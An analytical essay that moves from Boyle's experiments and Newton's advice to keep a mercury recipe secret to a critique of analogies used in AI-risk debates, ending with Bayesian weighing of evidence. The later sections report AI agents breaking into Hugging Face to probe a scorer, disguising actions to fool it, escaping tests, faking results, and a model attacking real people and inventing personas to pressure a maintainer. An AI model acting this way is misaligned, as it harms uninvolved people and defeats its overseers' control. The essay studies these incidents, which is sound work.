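Ordinary mercury mixes with gold without noticeably heating up. Alchemists argued about whether a purer or subtler mercury would give off heat when mixed with gold. They took such heat as a sign that the mercury might be the "philosophical mercury" needed for transmutation. Boyle had doubts, since well-travelled alchemists had admitted to him that they had never seen such a mercury, and when someone brought him a sample, he felt none of the promised heat.

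Then, in about 1652, he made one that worked. Hunter (2015), a historian who edited Boyle's works, writes that the recipe came from Starkey. Boyle waited until February 1676 to publish the result in the Royal Society's journal, *Philosophical Transactions*, with his initials reversed. As B. R., in *Of the Incalescence of Quicksilver with Gold, Generously Imparted by B. R.*, he described putting powdered gold in his left palm, adding up to twice its weight of the mercury and stirring with a finger. The mixture grew hot, sometimes reaching its peak in about a minute. He then tried to rule out other explanations:

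| Possible explanation | What Boyle did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was tricking him | Repeated the trial alone | Heat |
| He was imagining it | Had other people mix it in their own hands | They felt the heat |
| The metals were irritating his skin | Held the mixture in paper | Heat, though he felt it less |
| Acid left over from powdering the gold was reacting | Used beaten gold leaf, made without acid | Heat |
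| The mercury heated with any precious metal | Used powdered silver | No heat |

His witnesses included Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary and the journal's editor, and Lord Brouncker, the Society's president. The work was careful, and there is little reason to doubt that the mixture grew hot. The heat did not show that any metal had been transmuted, and Boyle did not claim that it did. He also declined to say that his mercury was the one the gold-makers meant.

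He also withheld the recipe. He wanted to know whether skilled readers thought the mercury's medical benefits would outweigh the "political inconveniences" if it turned out to be of the best kind and fell into "ill hands". He did not say what the inconveniences were, but a collapse in the value of money is an obvious possibility.

### Newton's advice

Newton read the paper on 25 April 1676 and wrote to Henry Oldenburg about it the next day. He was advising the editor who decided what the journal printed, and he asked Oldenburg to keep the letter private. The Royal Society's archive lists it as *Extract of a letter, from Isaac Newton to Henry Oldenburg*, although popular accounts sometimes say Newton wrote to Boyle.

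In the Newton Project's transcription, Newton begins by doubting that the mercury is much good. He suspects that it contains particles of another metal, coarser than the mercury's own, which jolt the gold as they mix with it and so produce heat. He compares this to aqua fortis (nitric acid), in which he thinks coarse salt particles do the same to whatever the acid dissolves. Since aqua fortis was of little use in medicine or in making things grow, he guesses the same is true of the mercury.

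Newton then turned to the danger. Others who knew how to make such a mercury had thought it best to keep the method secret, so it might "possibly be an inlet to something more noble". Nobody could reveal that without immense damage "if there should be any verity in the Hermetick writers", meaning the alchemical authorities. Newton was confident that Boyle would stay silent until he learned how much the discovery mattered, either from his own experience or from a true Hermetic philosopher, "if there be any such". Such philosophers, Newton wrote, understood other things besides transmutation, unless they were bragging.

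Newton's warning is much weaker than the phrase "immense dammage" alone suggests. The harm depends on the mercury leading to something greater and on the alchemical writers being right, and Newton vouches for neither. He proposes two judges, but one of them may not exist. He also never describes the damage or how it would come about, so nobody could check his reasoning step by step.

His only evidence of danger is other people's secrecy, and alchemists had many reasons for secrecy. The historian Jennifer Rampling, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says that much of their rhetoric was about knowledge too dangerous for "the ignorant or rapacious". But an alchemist might also have hoped to profit from a recipe, or wished to hide the fact that it didn't work. Making gold was also still a felony in England. Boyle himself said he was reluctant to publish because he feared that readers would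 send him questions, and his hands were too weak to write the answers.

Suppose that alchemists with a dangerous secret would keep quiet 95% of the time, and that those without one would keep quiet 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so someone who put the chance of a dangerous secret at 10% should raise it only to about 12% after learning of their silence. Even many silent alchemists would add little evidence if they were copying one another. For example, if Boyle had taken Newton's advice to keep quiet, the next reader could have counted him as one more expert who thought the secret too dangerous to publish.

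The advice to stay silent was more reasonable than the evidence for it. If the mercury was as useless as Newton suspected, silence would do little harm, and Boyle could end it once he knew more. Newton did not want the research to stop, and had a strong interest in it himself. *Newly purchased Newton alchemy manuscript to be put online* (Yirka, 2016) describes a recipe he copied out by hand for "sophick" mercury, a supposed ingredient of the philosophers' stone. He may have feared for the world, but he also belonged to a small circle that would lose its advantage if everyone had the recipe. Hunter writes that Oldenburg acted on Newton's hint, and the journal never printed anything like Boyle's paper again.

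### How transmutation arrived

An atom is gold if its nucleus has 79 protons. Lead has 82 and mercury has 80. Chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons around the nucleus. In a furnace at 1,000°C, an atom typically has about a tenth of an electronvolt of energy, while knocking one proton out of a lead nucleus takes about eight million electronvolts. The alchemists' furnaces fell short by a factor of tens of millions, and purer mercury or longer heating could not have made up the difference.

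But some elements change by themselves. In 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, found that the radioactive metal thorium steadily produced a gas chemically unlike thorium. Soddy later recalled telling Rutherford that this was transmutation. Rutherford begged him not to use the word, because people would take them for alchemists. By 1937 Rutherford was comfortable enough with the comparison to call a book *The Newer Alchemy*.

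His caution made sense, because false claims continued into the twentieth century. In 1924 the German chemist Adolf Miethe announced that he had found gold in the mercury of an electric lamp. Other chemists concluded that the gold had been in the materials all along, much as silver had been in the lead ore.

In 1941, three physicists at Harvard made real gold from mercury by bombarding it with fast neutrons. A neutron can enter a mercury nucleus and drive out a proton, leaving 79 protons, the number in gold. But the gold was radioactive, and most of it soon decayed back into mercury.

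The Large Hadron Collider has turned lead into gold, as alchemists hoped to do. It sends beams of lead nuclei towards each other at almost the speed of light. Most of the nuclei miss, but when two pass very close without colliding, the electric field of one can hit the other with a pulse of light strong enough to knock out three protons, which leaves a gold nucleus. CERN's *ALICE detects the transformation of lead into gold at the LHC* (2025) reports that the collider's four main experiments produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. Together they weighed 29 trillionths of a gram, and each broke apart almost as soon as it formed. Even at the highest rate CERN reports for one experiment, 89,000 nuclei a second, making a gram would take about a billion years.

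The alchemists were therefore right that one metal can become another, but wrong about what metals are and how to change them. The economic danger never came, because making gold costs far more than mining it.

Transmutation did become dangerous, but through Szilard's chain reaction. Reactors let engineers transmute uranium into plutonium by the kilogram, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

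The atomic bomb hardly counts as a successful prediction by Newton. He named no process that later evidence could confirm, and Boyle's mercury was not a step toward a nuclear reaction. Soddy's 1903 warning has a much better claim to have anticipated the bomb, because it rested on measurements.

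## Comparing AI researchers with alchemists, atomic scientists and doomsday movements

Since the 1960s, people have compared AI research with alchemy and drawn opposite conclusions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI, like alchemy, would fail to reach its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI researchers, like alchemists, do not understand their materials, but that the researchers will succeed anyway and kill everyone. Others compare AI researchers with the atomic physicists of 1939, or with religious groups that expected the world to end. Almost any two groups have something in common, so these comparisons are useful only if we can tell which similarities matter.

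### A test for arguments from analogy

Someone who argues from analogy lists ways in which a new case resembles a familiar one, then concludes that the new case shares some further feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785. The philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several also have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living things might inhabit those planets.

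In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as a table with a column for each case. Shared features are the positive analogy, and known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the new one, such as life on Mars in Reid's time. The argument's conclusion always comes from this last group.

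Counting similarities is not enough to judge an analogy. "Has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" follow the same logical rules, and swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causes of the outcome in the familiar case, and the differences to include nothing essential to those causes. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, sets similar conditions in his own theory. It must be possible to explain how the shared features led to the outcome in the familiar case, and there must be no strong reason to think this connection would break in the new one. Reid's argument is weak because nobody knew whether moons or rotation had anything to do with life on Earth.

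An analogy can be worth following up even when nobody knows whether the two cases share a cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. Metal points attracted the laboratory kind, so he asked whether they would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He used the analogy to choose an experiment, which takes much less evidence than showing that a conclusion is probable. Most comparisons between AI and older cases can likewise only suggest what to investigate, because nobody knows enough about superintelligence to say that the same causes are at work.

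### Dreyfus and the wrong level

By 1965, AI researchers had a record of early successes that had not led to further progress. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) describes a chess program that lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960, after its makers had announced great progress. Dreyfus considered machine translation, on which government agencies had spent about $16 million, the field's clearest failure.

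Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that alchemists, like AI researchers, had started with a success. The alchemists had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt, which encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He thought both groups were working at the wrong level. Chemical methods can't change one metal into another, and he thought digital computers couldn't tolerate ambiguity or sense which facts mattered, as people do when they understand a sentence. He concluded that major progress on such tasks would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

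The argument has some force, because Dreyfus named a cause that would explain both failures. But physicists know why a furnace can't change a nucleus, and Dreyfus had no comparable knowledge of what computers can't do. Digital computers now translate well and hold long conversations, using models that have learned from enormous amounts of text. In 1965, programmers mostly wrote the rules themselves. Dreyfus was right that those methods would not be enough, but progress did not require the different kind of machine he thought necessary.

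Dreyfus also parodied a common argument for optimism. Two AI researchers had written that no evidence, argument or theorem showed an insurmountable obstacle to human-level machine intelligence, and he rewrote their words as a fifteenth-century alchemist's case for the philosophers' stone. The parody is fair because the lack of a proof that something is impossible is a poor reason to expect it soon. Yet physicists did eventually turn one element into another, as Dreyfus acknowledged, so the alchemist's conclusion was partly true even though his argument was bad.

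Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar premise. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they argue that nothing in physics requires silicon minds to remain inferior to biological ones. That is probably true, but it doesn't help predict when superintelligence might be built. Their case that it is coming depends more on their other premises, that companies are trying to build it, expect to profit from it, and could use AI to speed up the work.

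### Rahimi's complaint and LeCun's reply

By 2017 AI worked well enough for Ali Rahimi, then at Google, to make nearly the opposite complaint. Accepting an award with Ben Recht at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that they understood poorly. Rahimi described a case in which a change to how the software rounded numbers had ruined a model's training. He granted that alchemists had made useful discoveries, but he was worried because people had begun to use poorly understood methods in health care and public debate.

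Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had done harm, because researchers had neglected neural networks, the basis of modern AI, for more than ten years when nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although in practice it often did. He compared using only methods with a good theory to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

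LeCun was right that researchers should not have waited for a theory, as the success of neural networks has since shown. But the steam engine is an awkward example for anyone worried about safety. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers made boilers safer partly by studying the wreckage, which worked because plenty of engineers survived each explosion.

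Windows on Theory, whose author teaches cryptography, compares alchemy to the codes people used before cryptography had a modern theory. Those codes suggest a parallel with AI that fits Rahimi's worry better than alchemy does. Anyone could see that such a code turned a message into nonsense, but its users could not tell whether an enemy could read it. Similarly, users of AI can judge a translation by reading it, but they can't infer from a model's good behaviour in ordinary use how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

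### Yudkowsky and Soares on a science that does not exist yet

Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI development is closer to alchemy than to science. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until a large model performs well, rather than designing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers and say what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who understand so little could not make a superintelligence safe.

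Yudkowsky and Soares treat disagreement among experts as a sign of the same ignorance. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from the book's online supplement, they note that the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that an immature field is usually a safe one, since physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. They think AI is different because engineers can grow it without understanding it, and they compare this to physicists growing ever larger bombs while still arguing about how the bombs worked.

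Alchemy itself gives little support to this conclusion. The alchemists' poor theory kept them from making gold, so they never had a powerful product to control. In Hesse's terms, the familiar case lacks the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares want to carry over to AI. The imaginary bombs fit their argument much better, but an imaginary case can show only that the danger is conceivable.

Albergotti suggests that the builders' ignorance may be more of a weakness in AI than a danger, because companies can't use unpredictable models for anything very important. But unpredictability did not stop OpenAI from running some 1,200 agents in July 2026, in the test that ended with the attack on Hugging Face.

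A sceptic can also compare the people who warn about AI with alchemists. Newton feared that a recipe could do immense damage, but he named no process that would cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a process, in a story in which an AI starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. But nobody has built such factories, and no measurement shows how quickly an AI could. The sceptic has a good point about those steps of the argument, but a much weaker one about the claim that AI systems are becoming more capable, which anyone can check.

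### What each group could check

We can compare the groups more usefully if we separate the things that make a science trustworthy:

| | Alchemists, about 1670 | Atomic physicists, 1939 | AI researchers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working products | Acids, alloys and medicines, but no gold | No reactor or bomb yet | Systems that millions of people use |
| Repeatable measurement | Some, such as Boyle's trials with heated mercury | Neutron counts from rival laboratories | Many tests of ability, few of the feared harm |
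| Theory | Detailed but wrong about metals | Incomplete, but good enough to say which number mattered | Predicts how performance improves, but rarely explains behaviour |
| Publication | Often in code or withheld | Open until 1940, then secret | Many papers, but companies withhold details of their best models |
| External checks | A few witnesses | Other laboratories could repeat the work | Outside evaluators, with access that companies control |

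AI researchers have far better products and measurements than the alchemists had, and they also have some theory. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, still predict performance reasonably well. But these formulas are of little use for predicting what a model will try to do.

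A weak theory makes experts' warnings less informative, and it does the same to their reassurances. Suppose an onlooker starts out thinking that a danger has a 10% chance of being real. In a field with a good theory, an expert gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the danger is real or not. In a field with a weak theory, the expert is right only 60% of the time. After hearing one expert, the onlooker should believe the following:

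| | Expert warns of the danger | Expert says there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Good theory | 50% | 1.2% |
| Weak theory | 14% | 6.9% |

When an expert's theory is weak, the onlooker's estimate ends up close to 10% whatever the expert says. A critic who calls AI researchers alchemists therefore has as much reason to discount LeCun's calm as Hubinger's alarm, and can't use the comparison to go from 10% to nearly zero. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that disagreement among experts is no comfort, but the immaturity of the field can't justify the certainty in their title either. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, and reasonably calls such confidence premature.

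### The nuclear analogy

People who take the warnings seriously usually prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these works object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where they differ. Hatz also describes three ways researchers use the comparison.

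Some comparisons borrow concepts from the Cold War. Each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, which gave both a reason not to start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted this idea to AI and argued that a country might hold back from seizing a decisive lead if it knew its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one of the works that Hatz reviewed warns that rivals would see an AI treaty the same way if it locked in one country's lead. Soviet spies also obtained secrets from the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos. Toby Ord concluded that secrets would probably leak from an AI company too, so a company that put off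 its safety research until just before it built a powerful AI would have little time before its rivals caught up.

Between 1944 and 1951, prominent people seriously considered placing atomic energy under international control, so similar proposals for AI are not obviously absurd.

Hatz makes a good case that comparing AI with nuclear history gives researchers ideas. Franklin used his list the same way, but this use doesn't make any forecast about AI more probable. The 43 works Hatz included are also a poor sample for judging the analogy, because all of them used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. A researcher who studied the comparison and gave up on it would probably not be among them.

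Another problem is that there has been only one nuclear age. Suppose a policy was followed by peace, and that peace is 90% likely if the policy is good and 30% likely if it is useless. One success then only triples the odds that the policy is good. Even that assumes nothing else explains the peace, and historians can't rerun the Cold War without the policy to check. Hatz notes that several of the researchers acknowledge this limit.

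The comparison also supports AI scientists' warnings less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares write that roughly 100 out of 100 scientists on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. Thermonuclear weapons did not exist at the time, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. It also concerns the effects of a weapon whose physics people largely understood. A closer parallel to superintelligence is the atomic bomb in early 1939, when Fermi and Szilard disagreed about whether a chain reaction was likely. The physicists agreed after measuring how many neutrons fission released.

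Success was also easier to recognise in physics. A chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. There may be no such moment for AI, because systems improve by degrees and people disagree about what would count as superintelligence. According to many of the works in the review, countries don't agree about the risks of AI the way they did about the risks of the bomb after 1945.

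Governments ran the atomic bomb projects in almost complete secrecy, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and sell access to them. Outsiders can therefore test a released model, which nobody outside the wartime project could have done with a bomb. But they can't test the unreleased models that worry the companies' own staff unless the companies give them access.

AI is harder to control than nuclear technology in some ways. Makrehchi considers the two similar in their consequences but not in their physics. A bomb needs rare materials and large factories, while anyone can cheaply copy a trained model once its developer has released it. Some researchers propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium, since few companies can make such chips. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controlling them does little to contain a model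 that has already leaked.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI is the harder problem because nuclear weapons can't copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink people. Kraus replies that one could as easily point out that the bomb was developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed from comparatively harmless chat assistants. Both differences are real, though neither settles how hard AI would be to control. A machine's ability to improve itself seems more relevant to that question than the harmlessness of earlier models.

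### The flood that did not come

Critics who find the comparison with atomic physicists too flattering compare worried AI researchers to doomsday movements instead. In both, they see small groups of believers who expect the world to end soon, give up careers because of it and follow a few revered figures. Kraus notes that The New York Times has called Yudkowsky "AI's prophet of doom".

An essay in Palladium compares modern fears of technological doom with millenarian movements, Christian groups that expected Christ to return and transform the world. It finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar, but notes that those groups looked forward to a permanent utopia brought about by God rather than machines.

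The comparison with doomsday movements draws heavily on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences to see what would happen when no flood came.

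They reported that the believers had hardly tried to win converts before the date. When neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, Martin announced a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. The believers then contacted newspapers and began to recruit eagerly. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. People who had given up too much to admit a mistake could ease this discomfort by persuading others. On this view, failed predictions would make committed believers in AI doom more zealous.

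*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive and reports that the psychologists' own notes contradict much of this story. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months. A magazine printed one of their announcements in September 1954, although the psychologists wrote in *When Prophecy Fails* that apparently nobody had published it. They also described similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists treated this as part of a quiet period. When she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December, they called it proselytising.

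Riecken had also influenced the group he was supposed to observe. Its members revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he pressed them to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over his beliefs, followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead told him, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back inside and declared that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and wrote the message that supposedly showed how believers explain away failure. Kelly reports that Martin later recanted and that the group dissolved.

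Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect in other groups. A study of Pentecostals who had expected an apocalypse found that they did not start recruiting afterwards, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruitment. Some scholars of religion still hold that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than groups that fall apart. One influential review gave five examples of survival, but he found that two of those groups had broken up immediately and a third had lost many members.

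SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older view. Kelly's evidence about recruitment before the flood date and Riecken's interference is strong because it comes from the psychologists' own records. It does not refute cognitive dissonance in general, which psychologists have also studied in laboratories. Laughead's words fit the theory, although he said them to comfort a man who was pretending to doubt.

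The famous case therefore can't show that people who warn of AI catastrophe would keep their view whatever happened. Some people who gave technical warnings changed their minds, including Drexler on runaway nanomachines and several of the biologists who met at Asilomar. Others, such as Ehrlich, gave up much less. It is better to judge people who warn about AI by asking what evidence would change their minds, and then seeing whether it does.

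### What the origin of a belief can and cannot show

If the critics are right that many people fear AI mainly because their friends do, those people's testimony deserves less weight, since they would hold the belief whether or not it was true. But concluding that the belief is false because of where it came from would be a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Imagine that a man in Martin's group says the local dam will burst on Friday because the extraterrestrials told him so. Nobody should believe him on that basis. If he also brings photographs of fresh cracks in the concrete, an engineer should go and look, because the state of the dam doesn't depend on his reason for visiting it. The man might have faked the photographs or left out the ones that showed sound concrete, so his beliefs still matter a little, but only until the engineer has inspected the dam.

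The origin of a belief therefore matters most where outsiders can't inspect the evidence, whether the belief is that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. Chan and colleagues cite published estimates of r, the returns to research effort. An economist who regards people worried about AI as a cult can still check the calculations. Readers can check much less about the steps from rapid progress to mass death, so they depend more on the judgement of people who often know one another. The critics are right to ask how belief in those steps spread.

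## From evidence to a probability and a decision

The origin of a belief can't show whether it is true, so people need a way to combine evidence about whether it is true. Bayes' rule gives how much each piece of evidence should change a probability, and a second formula gives the probability at which a precaution becomes worth taking. Nobody has measured most of the inputs for AI, so the probabilities, ratios and costs in the worked examples are illustrative.

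### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

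H has to be definite, so let it be the claim that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 unless people take further precautions.

The starting probability comes from a reference class. If none of n earlier cases ended in disaster, a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of disaster in the next case at 1/(n + 2). The rule gives 2% after 48 failed predictions of global catastrophe, but 11% after the seven by Baldwin, Wells, Russell and others. Nobody has a list of 48 independent failed predictions, so 2% is a guess. Mazur's 58% would be a worse starting probability, because it comes from health scares.

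The next step is to multiply by a ratio for each kind of evidence. Here are two readers who both start at 2%:

| | Worried reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |
| Ratio for the mechanism | 2 | 1 |
| Ratio for the source | 1.25 | 1 |
| Ratio for direct observation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Combined ratio | 5 | 0.5 |
| Final odds | 0.102 | 0.0102 |
| Final probability | 9% | 1% |

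The worried reader thinks a real danger is twice as likely as an imaginary one to come with a mechanism that others can partly check. The sceptic replies that the part others can check stops well short of mass death, and that AI researchers would be issuing warnings whether or not the danger was real. The sceptic also thinks a truly dangerous AI would have hidden its misbehaviour better than the agents of 2026 did.

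These readers' estimates differ by a factor of about nine because of modest disagreements about three ratios. A reader who starts at 2% would need a combined ratio of at least 5.4 to reach Hubinger's "more than 10%".

### Counting the same evidence once

Multiplying ratios works only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. For two pieces of evidence, A and B:

combined ratio = [P(A|H) / P(A|not H)] × [P(B|H and A) / P(B|not H and A)]

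If a researcher signs a warning only because of the attack on Hugging Face, the signature adds almost no evidence for someone who has already taken the attack into account. When Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry into OpenAI, his letter cited three Anthropic researchers who each put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Three colleagues who see the same internal results count as fewer than three independent opinions.

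Incidents overlap too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If someone gives each case a ratio of only 1.1 and multiplies all 44, the combined ratio is 66, which raises a 2% probability to 57%. But multiplying treats the cases as independent, and many of them probably share causes. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that one testing firm, Irregular, was evaluating the agents in several of the escapes.

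Estimating the rate of incidents also requires knowing how many runs there were. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defined a "control incident" as one in which a highly capable agent significantly exceeds its limits without anyone telling it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that countries now need a common way to record these incidents and near misses. Such a record would be much more useful if it also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

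### What the Hugging Face attack supports

People had at least two theories of how AI agents might become dangerous. In one, agents rewarded for finishing tasks will break rules when permitted methods fail. In another, sufficiently capable agents will seek power for their own aims and hide this from people.

The attack of July 2026 fits the first theory very well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their makeshift message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but believed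 that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. It made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The second theory gets weaker support. Some agents stopped pursuing their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might help the group, which is how a power-seeking system might begin. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents disguised some of their actions. But they were trying to fool the scorer, took little care to hide from people, and often got in one another's way.

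The same event can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. An attack like this by mid-2026 might have had a 60% chance if agents will often break rules to finish hard tasks, and a 5% chance if training reliably keeps them within their limits, which gives a ratio of 12. For the claim that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, the chances might be 60% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, a ratio of only 2. This ratio is lower because many futures in which AI stays manageable would also include an early attack of this kind.

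Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a stronger conclusion in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure describes how severe the behaviour looked to her, not the probability of takeover. Nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. She also forecast that the best agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. This forecast is more useful because evaluators can test it by the end of February 2027.

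A reader of the post suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This explains the evidence at least as well as a desire for power does. It is only partly reassuring, because a capable enough system that will do almost anything to finish a task could also cause great harm.

The attack also counts against the assumption that developers will notice trouble quickly. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know this. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. However, OpenAI did stop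 the agents once it understood what they were doing.

METR took no payment for its investigation, but it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR's findings informed OpenAI's own report, so the two documents don't count as two independent confirmations.

### The British tests

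The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, most of them in one sustained effort. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

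Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but this isn't a failure rate for products on sale, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

In a follow-up study, AISI tested an innocent explanation for the attacks, that the agent thought its targets were part of the exercise (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). Researchers repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and it attacked just as often. If simple confusion had caused the attacks, the correction should have reduced them.

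The result is hard to interpret because the model justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated. AISI has also found that models that acknowledge cheating often describe it as allowed, possibly because they misunderstand the rules. We therefore can't determine from the tests whether Mythos 5 had bad aims or reasoned badly in favour of finishing its task, though they show that accurate information was not enough to stop it. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

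Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a newer test of ability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

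The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. The result moderately supports Amodei's claim about what a swarm could do by September 2027, but seizing one small network is much easier than holding much of the internet while people try to take it back.

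### The evidence for calm

The most relevant evidence on the other side is Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The company found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research and rated the risk "low".

How strongly this counts as evidence depends on the forecast being tested. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion during 2027 should have expected research to be speeding up sharply by September 2026. If the chance of no doubling by then was 30% under that forecast and 98% if no explosion was coming, the likelihood ratio is about 0.3, which is substantial evidence against the forecast.

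But Chan and colleagues wrote of months-long projects being automated by mid-2028, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also expected automation later. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026). If such forecasts gave an 85% chance of no doubling by September 2026, the ratio is 0.87, and the finding barely changes the probability.

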